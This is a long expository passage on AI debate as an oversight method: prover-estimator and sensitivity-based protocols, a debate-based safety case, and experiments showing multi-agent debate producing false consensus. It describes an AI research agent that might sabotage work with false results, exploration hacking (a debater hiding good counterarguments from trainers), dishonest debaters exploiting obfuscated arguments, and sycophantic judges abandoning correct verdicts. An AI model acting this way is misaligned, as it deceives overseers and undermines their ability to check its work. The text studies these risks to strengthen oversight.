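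In the example of the 20 sub-claims, Bob can say that Alice's conclusion is false and that exactly one sub-claim is false, with equal probability for each. He then gives each sub-claim a 95 percent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. Suppose Alice picks a sub-claim and says that 95 percent is too low. Nineteen times out of 20, the judge finds it true and she gains 0.05. The other time, the judge finds it false and she loses 0.95. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she said that 95 percent was too high. She could gain on average only if she knew more about the flaw's location than Bob's probabilities reflect.

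Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob whose probabilities she cannot distinguish from the truth on average, and who needs only a limited multiple of her computing power. That multiple grows roughly as $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims in a round. For 20 sub-claims it is about $10^{18}$, so a real debate would have to split each claim into only a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but constructing him by its method requires knowing the right answers, so a developer would have to hope that training finds him.

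Bob must also know whatever Alice knows. If Alice can see the flaw and Bob can't, she can steer the debate away from it and exploit his uncertainty. Irving responded to this objection in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the 2025 post in which he and Brown-Cohen announced the protocol. He said the debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and he expected the guarantee to fail if Alice were a much stronger model.

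### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

An honest Alice can also have trouble with the same 20 sub-claims. Suppose that all of them are true, and so is her conclusion. A dishonest Bob says that the conclusion is false. He claims that exactly one sub-claim is false but that he doesn't know which, so he again gives each a 95% probability of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only five percentage points off on each sub-claim, so Alice can win just 0.05 by exposing his error on any one of them. Bob gives the same probabilities when he is honest, and the judge has nothing else in the debate to distinguish the two cases.

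The protocol therefore needs Alice to find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the sub-claims, and let $M(z)$ be the conclusion they lead to. Now replace $z$ with random answers $z'$ in which each individual answer has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every such $z'$,

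$$P[M(z')\neq M(z)]\le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

An argument that needs all 20 of its sub-claims has $\rho=20$, because a 5 percent chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to fail. If the conclusion needs a majority of studies to support it and two thirds do, $\rho$ is 4, however many studies there are. The 2025 preprint used a different definition, based on the probability of each sub-claim given the others, and its main theorem contained an error. Three new co-authors on the 2026 version found and fixed the error.

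Stability matters for usefulness but not for safety, because only an honest Alice needs it. An honest Bob can keep the reward for a false conclusion low whether or not Alice's argument is stable. If a conclusion is true but Alice has no stable argument for it, she loses on average. The developer then doesn't get a correct answer, but the debate does not train the model to give a wrong one. Similarly, a code reviewer who cannot find a bug in a long, untested function can still doubt that it works. A programmer whose code is correct has to write enough tests to show that it works, which may not always be possible.

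Barnes objected, in a comment on the 2025 post, that the protocol does not solve her original examples. Designers could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and requiring stability rejects many of these, including proofs in which every step matters. A developer could allow $\rho=20$ for the argument with 20 sub-claims, but the reward for honesty would then be about as small as under random checking.

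How serious this objection is depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using software such as Lean to check mathematical proofs, and debate to handle claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Someone still has to judge whether those pieces are independent, because ten studies that rely on one faulty dataset provide much less support than they seem to.

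### A simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li et al., 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. Four of the six people who wrote the corrected paper also worked on this one. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a sub-claim at random for the next round. At the end, a person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's.

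Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with a probability proportional to a weight that anyone can calculate. Each weight is zero or more, and any set of changed answers that would reverse the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. Bob uses the weights that meet these conditions with the smallest sum. This sum measures how sensitive the argument is, and Li and colleagues show that it equals $\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her wrong answers would reverse it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of them with a probability of at least $1/\rho$, without knowing which answers are wrong.

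In the previous section's example, 66 of the 99 papers are supporting, so reversing the majority takes at least 17 changes. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. If all 20 sub-claims are essential, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 20.

The new protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, those that Alice can break down in a stable way, but its guarantee is stronger in two respects. First, the chance of catching a false answer has the same minimum for every question, whereas prover-estimator debate is safe only on average across questions, so Bob may still do badly on a particular one. Second, neither debater needs to know the other's strategy. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate assumes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob finds the best response to it. A Bob who does well against one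 Alice may do badly against another, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend several training updates to Bob for each update to Alice. In the new protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

Over $d$ rounds, the chance of exposing a false answer is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho=4$ and three rounds, that is one in 64 for a single debate, and 200 repetitions raise it to about 96 percent. If every claim had 99 sub-claims, a full audit would check about 970,000 claims at the lowest level. But the calculation assumes that the judge never misjudges the last sub-claim. In that case, an honest Alice never loses, so a single loss proves that she lied. If the judge is wrong 1 percent of the time, an honest Alice has about an 87 percent chance of losing at least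 one of 200 debates. The developer would have to compare loss rates instead, which takes many more debates.

The new protocol doesn't help with the argument that has 20 essential sub-claims. If the rules allow a sensitivity of at most 4, Alice loses even when she is honest. If they allow 20, Bob again has a 5 percent chance of finding the error. He would need about 60 debates to reach a 95 percent chance, while a full step audit needs only 20 checks.

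Li and colleagues prove that better rules alone cannot fix this. If Bob and the judge can learn about the sub-claims only by asking for human judgements, together they need on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements. A better protocol would have to use something else, such as Bob's own knowledge of the subject. Barnes likewise hopes for a protocol that shows when the debaters would easily have found any flaw, so that the absence of an objection counts as evidence.

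*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one way Bob could try to challenge Alice's argument that a number has no factors. He secretly multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If she says it has no factors either, he can prove her wrong. For some problems, though, Bob cannot feasibly create a test question that looks like the real ones and has an answer he knows. Alice could also reply "I don't know" to the test question, which counts against her only if the judge has reason to think the two questions are equally hard.

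### What a safety case needs from the protocol

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for thinking that a system can be used safely in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues the training while the agent is in use. It must then defend four claims:

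- Training has brought the debaters close to the equilibrium of the debate game.
- At that equilibrium, the agent is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
- The error rate stays low while the agent is in use.
- Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The second claim depends most directly on the protocol. At equilibrium, debaters with realistic computing power must not benefit from dishonesty. Ordinary recursive debate doesn't meet this requirement, because an obfuscated argument lets a dishonest debater win or force a draw. Buhl and colleagues planned to use prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the shorter version that the UK AI Security Institute posted online, allows the estimator only a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover. Buhl and colleagues accept that the protocol may give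 no answer when an argument is unstable, but say it would not be very useful if this happened for a large share of the agent's questions.

An average-case guarantee fits the second claim, which is also about a fraction of questions. A guarantee for each question would be more valuable for the finished research papers that the agent sends to the company's staff. The proposal in the online version is to debate each paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. But with an average-case protocol, Bob might misjudge the same paper in every debate. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, each repetition is another chance to catch a false claim, if the argument is stable and the judge is right about the last step.

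Neither protocol rules out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The company would need separate evidence that this isn't happening, as well as reliable enough human judgements on the questions at the end of each debate. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety case from their sketch.

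## The statistical case for and against judging only final answers

In cooperative debate, a vote on final answers can decide the outcome without anyone finding a faulty step. The statistical argument for voting depends on the agents making different mistakes.

### How shared errors weaken a vote

Suppose three agents face a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three are right 34.3 percent of the time and exactly two are right 44.1 percent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. This is a small case of the Condorcet jury theorem. If each of $M$ independent voters ($M$ being odd) is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

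$$P_{\text{maj}}=\sum_{k=\lceil M/2\rceil}^{M}\binom{M}{k}p^k(1-p)^{M-k}$$

which approaches 1 as $M$ grows, provided $p$ is above one half.

Now the agents copy one another half the time. When they do, all three give the same answer, which is right 70 percent of the time. Otherwise they answer independently, as before. Each agent's accuracy is unchanged.

| | Independent | Copying half the time |
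|---|---|---|
| One agent is right | 70% | 70% |
| The majority is right | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| All three are wrong | 2.7% | about 16% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 7% | 24% |

Copying lowers the majority's accuracy by about four percentage points but makes unanimous error six times as common. A developer who tracks only accuracy would see a slightly worse system and could miss that agreement is now a much weaker sign of a correct answer. The errors are also harder to repair, because nearly two thirds of wrong verdicts are unanimous, compared with one in eight when agents are independent, and a unanimous verdict leaves no dispute to examine.

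Agents don't have to read one another to copy in this sense, because models that share training data can fall into the same trap separately. Adding more of them helps only up to a point. In the example, even a huge group would be right just 85 percent of the time, since half the time it is no better than one agent. Yang and colleagues give the general formula. If $\rho$ is the average correlation between two agents' correctness, the share of $N$ agents who are right has variance

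$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With $\rho=0$ this approaches zero as $N$ grows, but otherwise it never falls below $p(1-p)\rho$. The copying agents have $\rho=0.5$, so a thousand of them give about as steady a result as two independent agents.

Combining judgments can still improve accuracy when their errors are partly correlated. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers that used the same model with different inputs were each 85 to 87 percent accurate. Their majority vote reached 87.7 percent, while independent errors would have given about 94 percent. Sometimes the gain disappears. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three judges beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

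With more than two possible answers, the right one doesn't need majority support. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that if it is the most likely of $K$ answers, ahead of the next by a margin $\Delta$, a vote of $N>K/\Delta^2$ independent agents picks it with probability at least

$$1-e^{-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K}\,-\,1\right)^2}$$

With four answers and a margin of 10 points, the bound applies only above 400 agents, so it gives no guarantee for a group of five. The same reasoning applies when the most popular answer is wrong. If 34 is the most popular answer to the shop problem, a larger vote is more likely to return 34.

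### What debate adds before the vote

Agents can vote without any discussion, so Choi and colleagues examined what the discussion contributes. In their model, an agent holds a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, it adds 1 to the weight of an answer for each agent that gave it, itself included. Let $p_t$ be the agent's probability of answering correctly at round $t$, and $\alpha_{t-1}$ all the agents' weights a round earlier. Then

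$$\mathbb{E}[p_t\mid\alpha_{t-1}]=p_{t-1}$$

A process with this property is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is also a martingale. It rises and falls, but the expected amount after the next bet always equals the current amount.

In one example, three agents start with a weight of 0.7 on the right answer and 0.3 on the wrong one. They are easily swayed because each answer they read counts as much as everything they believed before.

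| Right answers in the first round | How often this happens | Each agent's chance of being right in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.3% | 92.5% |
| 2 | 44.1% | 67.5% |
| 1 | 18.9% | 42.5% |
| 0 | 2.7% | 17.5% |

Averaged over the four cases, an agent's chance of being right is still 70 percent after the discussion. But all three agents now hold the same belief, so their errors are correlated, as they would be if the agents had copied one another. Under the model's rules, this lowers the vote's accuracy from 78.4 to 74.5 percent and raises the chance that all three agents are wrong from 2.7 to 6.6 percent.

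The theorem requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it listens to. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but it can fail when each agent sees only some of the others. With different kinds of agents, individual beliefs can drift as weaker agents learn from stronger ones. Choi and colleagues show that the group's pooled belief is still a martingale if everyone reads everyone and all the agents' weights have the same total. In this theoretical setup, mixing different kinds of agents is therefore not enough to make the group as a whole drift towards the truth.

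A more important assumption is that agents only count answers. In the shop problem, B and C would treat agent A's working only as one more vote for 33. An agent that could spot the invalid "so" would give less weight to the answers that rely on it. This would bias the debate towards correction, and the theorem would no longer hold. The theorem applies to debate among agents that don't check steps, so it isn't evidence that checking steps is useless.

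The model fits some real debates better than others. Choi and colleagues ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on seven benchmarks. On four of them, the agents' average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less over five rounds. On formal logic it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent, which would not be expected from a neutral process. Across all seven benchmarks, a vote without debate was right 76.9 percent of the time, a vote after five rounds of debate 70.5 percent, and a single agent 72.1 percent. Debate did improve accuracy on some tasks, including commonsense questions, where two rounds gave 85.7 percent against 83.0 for the vote without debate. With three GPT-4 agents, the differences were under two points in either direction. All these models are old, and stronger ones may be better at telling a good argument from a bad one.

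Choi and colleagues tested how much a bias towards correction could help by freezing each agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68 percent instead of 50. This method requires knowing the answers, so they also tried two substitutes based on the majority. In one, an agent that agreed with the previous round's majority kept its answer. In the other, each agent adopted the majority answer with a probability of 30 percent. Both were more accurate than ordinary debate but, on average, slightly less accurate than the plain vote. Both also favor the majority answer whether or not it is right.

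Confidence can bias a debate in a way that doesn't depend on the majority. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, prove that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents weight answers by confidence and more confident answers are more often right. Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach two small models to report calibrated confidence and to use other agents' confidence. They also started some debates with more varied answers, picking five of ten samples to include as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one agent began with the right answer from 79 to 91 percent.

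With both changes, Qwen scored 36.1 percent on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 33.5 for a plain vote and 33.9 for ordinary debate. The gain is small, but the extra training doesn't seem to explain all of it. Zhu and colleagues trained other copies just to choose the best answer, and the versions that used confidence did better in 15 of 16 comparisons. So debate can improve on a vote without checking individual reasoning steps, as long as something other than the number of supporters distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

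### How false alarms add up

Final answers are also easy to compare. A program can detect that 33 and 34 differ without analyzing either solution, but it has to find the answers first. On grade-school math problems, Choi and colleagues found that voting scored 94.0 percent and debate 88.7 percent when agents wrote their answers in a fixed format. With an older method of extracting answers from free text, debate appeared to win, with 75.3 percent to voting's 67.0.

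Steps are harder to identify than final answers, because there is no single correct way to divide a solution. Whether a step is acceptable can also be a matter of opinion. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave their human labelers a "neutral" option for steps that were technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. A strict checker might reject a solution for such a step even though its answer is right, while a vote on final answers would still count it.

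Even a rare mistake by the step checker becomes common over a long solution. Suppose that it wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of sound steps, that these false alarms are independent, and that one flag is enough to reject a solution. A sound solution with $n$ steps is then rejected with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For $f=0.02$ and $n=20$, the chance of rejecting a sound solution is about 33 percent. If the error rate per step stayed the same, the chance would be 10 percent for the same solution written in five longer steps and 64 percent in 50 shorter ones. To reject no more than 5 percent of sound 20-step solutions, the checker could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 390. Measured error rates vary widely with the checker and the subject.

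This loss is close to its maximum when false alarms are independent. At a 2 percent rate per step, the checker raises an average of 0.4 false alarms per 20-step solution. If they came in clusters of four, because some solutions are written in an unfamiliar style, they would hit only 10 percent of sound solutions. But they would always hit the same kind of solution, which might include those of a correct minority with an unusual method.

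The loss matters more when rejected solutions are hard to replace. Suppose 70 percent of solutions are sound and the rest each contain one bad step, which the checker catches 80 percent of the time. About half of all solutions then pass, and 92 percent of those are sound. If more solutions are easy to generate, the higher accuracy is worth the loss. But a group with only three solutions to choose from could throw away the only right one.

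A developer can also avoid the all-or-nothing rule. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the checker's probabilities that each step was correct and chose the solution with the highest product. One doubtful step lowers a solution's rank without eliminating it, but the product still favors short solutions. If each step has a probability of 0.98, the product is 0.90 for five steps and 0.67 for twenty. A disputed-step check mostly avoids this problem because the judge rules on only one step. But as the proofs about adversarial debate showed, a dishonest debater can steer the dispute to a step that the judge is likely to get wrong.

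Flags also have an advantage over votes because debaters can reply to them. If B and C outvote A, A learns only that they disagree. If a checker objects to the line "the tax on 30 is 3", A can explain that shops charge tax on the sale price. If such replies overturn three quarters of false alarms, the effective false-alarm rate drops to 0.5 percent per step, and the checker rejects about 10 percent of sound 20-step solutions instead of 33 percent. Replies can also persuade the judge to accept bad steps, so the benefit depends on the judge being harder to persuade of false claims than of true ones.

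### Right answers with wrong reasoning

The other main argument for judging each step is that a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. In the shop problem, an agent could make two mistakes that cancel out and still get 33. This does no harm if the buyer only wants the price, but it matters if a student will learn from the solution or if the next calculation reuses one of its intermediate results.

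In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways to end a debate and noticed a related weakness in voting. Plausible answers that contained some false statements could easily win. They suggest that this is why requiring agents to agree beat voting by 2.8 percentage points on tests of knowledge, since each agent had to accept what the others wrote. On reasoning tasks, voting was ahead by 13.2 points, mostly because of two of the three datasets.

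Older research on training gives a better idea of how often models reach right answers through wrong reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on a model's final result, with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. On grade-school problems, the two produced similar rates of wrong final answers, 23.5 percent after training on outcomes and 22.3 percent after training on human-written solutions.

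The models differed more in their reasoning. Human raters looked for wrong steps in solutions with the right answer. They found at least one in 12.4 percent of solutions from the best model trained directly on final answers, which had only five worked examples to imitate, and in 3.8 percent of those from the best process-based model. These figures are rough, because they rest on 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The rates fall to 2.1 and 0.5 percent if both raters must find an error, and rise to 22.8 and 7.1 percent if one is enough.

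Uesato and colleagues also found that feedback on answers can teach a model something about reasoning steps. They trained a reward model, which scores solutions, only on whether final answers were right, but its scores matched human labels of the steps better than they matched the answer labels it was trained on. Training with this reward model instead of direct answer checking reduced the rate of wrong reasoning from 12.4 to 5.5 percent.

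In 2023, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder competition problems, a version of GPT-4 and about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When their process-trained reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and math exams, it scored 72.9 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for an outcome-trained reward model and 61.3 percent for a majority vote.

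This advantage could have come from avoiding bad labels, since a program that checks only answers accepts a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. Lightman and colleagues tested this with smaller models by having their best step checker judge whether each whole solution was sound, which removed most of the bad labels. The outcome-trained model improved, but it still did worse than a model trained on the same solutions and also shown where the first mistake was, so knowing an error's location was useful in itself. OpenAI said in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that it did not know how far the result would extend beyond math, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) still treated that as an open question for fields such as medicine and law.

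### Does learning from answers need more data?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) challenges the idea that outcome supervision is inherently harder to learn from. In its setting, a developer has many past solutions, each with only a total score. The developer finds a rule that assigns points to individual steps so that the points add up to the known totals, then trains a new model with those points.

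The obvious worry is that errors cancel. The rule might give one step a point too many and the next a point too few, so that every total looks right. A new model that took the first step without the second would then get the wrong score. Jia and colleagues prove that such errors can't stay hidden if many solutions pass through the same intermediate states. When different beginnings lead to the same state and different endings follow it, the points can't cancel in every combination. Their bound on the error in a new model's expected score is, up to a constant,

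$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $|\mathcal D|$ the number of past solutions, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of scoring rules under consideration and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the new model is more likely than the old one to reach a given state and take a given step there. For a fixed accuracy, the number of solutions needed grows with the cube of $H$, which is far better than exponential growth but can still be a lot of data.

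The weak point for language models is $C$. If the state of the shop problem is just the current price, every solution that reaches 30 dollars passes through the same state. But a language model's state is usually all the text so far, so two solutions never share a state after their wording first differs. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then becomes a ratio of probabilities for entire solutions. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence.

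The theorem also assumes a fixed set of past solutions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that gather new data as they go. It presents an efficient method for many problems, but also a problem only two steps long in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from steps. Process supervision is therefore sometimes much better in theory, but it is unknown how often real reasoning tasks resemble those cases.

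### What carries over from training to debate

In these training experiments, outcome supervision compared each answer with a known correct one, while a vote compares the agents' answers only with one another. If all three agents wrongly answer 34, outcome supervision rejects the answer and a vote accepts it. The good results of outcome supervision are therefore no reason to trust a consensus. Neither is the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because it concerns how many scored examples a learner needs, whereas a debate has to settle one question that nobody has scored.

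The finding about wrong reasoning carries over to debate because it concerns the solutions themselves. Locating an error is probably useful in debate too, because a debater can respond to a specific objection. The training results apply most directly to the models that check steps or judge debates. A developer can train these models on problems with known answers and then use them where the answers are unknown, if what the models learned still works there.

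Lightman and colleagues also point out that when a final answer is hard to check, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to looking for its first mistake. This weakens the argument that judging only final answers saves effort in adversarial debate. People want debate for questions of this kind, and a judge who looks only at the answers doesn't find out which one is right.

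## Experiments on how answer-level debate produces false consensus

In the statistical examples, agents that copied one another lost little accuracy but became far more likely to be unanimously wrong. Experiments on cooperative debate between language models show a similar pattern, and most of the change happens in the first exchange.

### One round removes most disagreement

*Unanimity Without Persuasion* studies how seven language models from seven companies, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judge whether programs are correct. Other models wrote the 600 programs as answers to standard coding exercises, and a full set of tests shows which ones work. The judges first voted independently. Then, in each of three debate rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and voted again.

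On the 291 programs for which every judge gave a usable verdict in all rounds, unanimity rose from 39.5 percent before debate to 95.2 percent after one round and 99.3 percent after three. Over the three rounds, the majority's accuracy rose from 91.8 to 92.4 percent. Before debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, it was wrong about 22, and no judge dissented on any of them. A developer who sent every split vote to a human reviewer would have caught two thirds of the errors before debate and none after three rounds.

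The same thing happened to an automatic check. The experiment replaced one judge's vote with the pass-or-fail result of running a fifth of each exercise's tests. One vote out of seven can change the outcome only if the judges are split four to three. Replacing each judge in turn gave 2,037 substitutions per round. Before debate, eight of them changed the verdict, always from wrong to right. After one, two or three rounds, none did. Those eight involved only two programs, so this is better evidence that debate removes the opportunity for correction than that the check was very useful before debate. Across all 600 programs, 98 had a four-to-three split before debate. The substituted vote raised accuracy on those by 5.8 percentage points, but this gain could be due to chance.

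A check that could overrule the whole panel would not need a close vote, but it would have to find errors with no dissent to show where they were. Letting the test result overrule any verdict after debate produced two wrong changes for every right one.

The 291 programs were easier than average, because the experiment dropped a program as soon as any judge gave a reply that software could not read as a verdict. Of the programs dropped in the first debate round, 31 percent had started with a four-to-three split, compared with 4 percent of those that remained. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in nearly all of these failures. Without it, unanimity on 298 programs still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 percent in one round. In a smaller run on 141 math problems, unanimity similarly rose from 73.8 to 97.2 percent, and the number of unanimous wrong verdicts rose from one to seven.

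### Second thoughts, displayed verdicts and arguments

The judges might have converged because good arguments persuaded them, because they followed the majority, or because a second look changes votes anyway. To separate these explanations, *Unanimity Without Persuasion* repeats the first debate round with different information. These are the results for the 280 programs that had usable verdicts in every version:

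| What each judge saw before voting again | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|
| First vote, for comparison | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again carefully | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

A second look alone produced about 80 percent of the rise in unanimity. Showing real verdicts added six points, and showing reasoning added another four. The four-point gain is only a rough measure of persuasion, because reasoning also makes the prompt longer and a 400-character excerpt can omit the decisive point.

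The displayed verdicts affected which way judges changed their votes more than how often they changed them. In the real debate, 96 percent of changed votes moved towards the majority that the judge saw, compared with 90 percent when the verdicts shown were random. One judge who had correctly found a bug withdrew the objection, writing, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

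In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used similar controls to test five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On questions where the agents disagreed, 37 percent of answers changed when agents reconsidered alone. Of the answers that stayed the same, 29 percent changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw its peers' choices but not their reasoning. Of these 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Another 487 answers changed only when agents also saw the reasoning. Of these, 166 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 146 corrected a mistake.

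Following peers sometimes corrects an agent's answer. When Hao and colleagues compared agents with equal support from their peers, wrong agents who could see a right answer adopted it 33 percent of the time, while right agents switched to a wrong answer 24 percent of the time. But among the wrong agents who had kept their answer when reconsidering alone, about half had no peer with the right answer.

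On disputed questions, individual agents were right 45.9 percent of the time after reading one another's reasoning, compared with 42.2 percent after reconsidering alone. Across all questions, however, the majority vote was right 77.35 percent of the time in both cases, and the exchange used 57 percent more tokens, the pieces of text that models process. One likely reason the vote did not improve is that an agent that joins an already correct majority raises its own score without changing the result.

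Models vary greatly in how often they change their answers when they reconsider without seeing their peers' responses. On the same test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 percent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 percent. Without this condition as a control, researchers can mistake a model's instability for conformity.

### Debate compared with revising alone

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared debate with isolated self-correction in groups of ten copies of one small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B). After giving a first answer, the agents had two chances to revise it. In debate, each saw its nine peers' answers, confidence and shortened reasoning. In isolated self-correction, each received the same revision prompt without peer responses. In a noise control, each saw reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether the longer prompt was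 itself a distraction.

They measured two rates. The vulnerability rate $v$ is the chance that an agent with a right answer gives a wrong one in the next round, and the recovery rate $r$ is the chance that an agent with a wrong answer gives a right one:

$$v=P(\text{wrong}_t\mid\text{right}_{t-1}),\qquad r=P(\text{right}_t\mid\text{wrong}_{t-1})$$

A recovery rate $r$ above the vulnerability rate $v$ does not guarantee improvement, because the two rates apply to different agents. If a share $a$ of agents is right, then in the next round $(1-a)r$ of all agents switch from wrong to right and $av$ switch from right to wrong. These balance when $a=r/(r+v)$, and accuracy moves towards that level as long as the rates stay the same.

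The table shows results after the final debate round on two benchmarks. GSM-Hard contains grade-school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions in five difficult subjects, such as college physics. Agreement is the average share of agents that give the most common answer.

| Model and test | Team accuracy, alone → debate | Agreement, alone → debate | Vulnerability in debate | Recovery in debate |
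|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 61.0% → 58.8% | 73.0% → 83.5% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 41.0% → 39.3% | 46.5% → 67.6% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 48.3% → 20.7% | 55.2% → 42.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 66.7% → 60.7% | 81.7% → 90.1% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 47.7% → 45.0% | 64.0% → 79.6% | 21.4% | 15.8% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 65.3% → 62.0% | 84.1% → 83.5% | 14.8% | 17.7% |

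On GSM-Hard, Qwen showed the usual pattern of false consensus, with agreement rising by more than ten points while accuracy fell slightly. Ministral's agreement fell instead, because its agents abandoned right answers without settling on the same wrong one. Its two rates balance at an accuracy of 13 percent, close to the 14 percent of individual answers that were right in the last round.

Peers' solutions seem to have caused only part of Ministral's drop in accuracy in debate. On GSM-Hard, Ministral scored 48.3 percent alone, 31.3 percent in the noise control, which put irrelevant reasoning in the prompt, and 20.7 percent in debate. Qwen also scored higher with irrelevant reasoning, at 63.2 percent, than with its peers' actual solutions. Vulnerability rates need a control too, since Qwen's rate on GSM-Hard was 6.2 percent without any peers, almost as high as in debate.

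Debate also reduced the number of questions on which at least one agent still had the right answer. On MMLU-Hard, that share was 69 percent for Llama after debate, compared with 89 percent after solitary revision, and 74 percent compared with 88 for Qwen. Luck may explain part of the difference, because agents who spread their answers over four options will often include the right one. But GSM-Hard has no list of options to pick from, and in 96 of the 100 trials where Ministral succeeded alone and failed in debate, at least one agent had the right answer before the debate began. A check of the disputed steps at that point would have had a correct solution to work with.

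The Qwen result on GSM-Hard comes from 1,017 problems, and the other results in the table come from 100 each, all with three runs. The differences in accuracy for Llama are too small to be conclusive. Debate did not score higher in any of the six comparisons, and it used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens.

### Who abandons a right answer

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten groups of three agents. Some groups mixed GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B. They compared each group's vote on its first answers with its vote after two rounds of debate, using five random samples of 100 questions from each of three tests. Debate lowered accuracy on commonsense questions in all ten groups and on general knowledge in seven. On grade-school math, it raised accuracy in six groups. Many of the differences were small, but the group with one Llama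 and two Mistral agents fell from 40 to 28 percent on general knowledge, and the group with one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents rose from 88.4 to 92.8 percent on math.

Overall, Wynn and colleagues saw agents change from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. This explains the loss of accuracy, but it does not mean that agents are easier to mislead than to correct, since agents that are usually right have more right answers to lose. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent in the group shared it, which is Agent A's position in the shop problem.

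Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others at the expense of the truth, is one possible cause. Wynn and colleagues tried to counter it by telling agents that they would earn a payoff for each right answer and should maximize their total. Harmful changes did not become significantly less common, and in many cases they increased.

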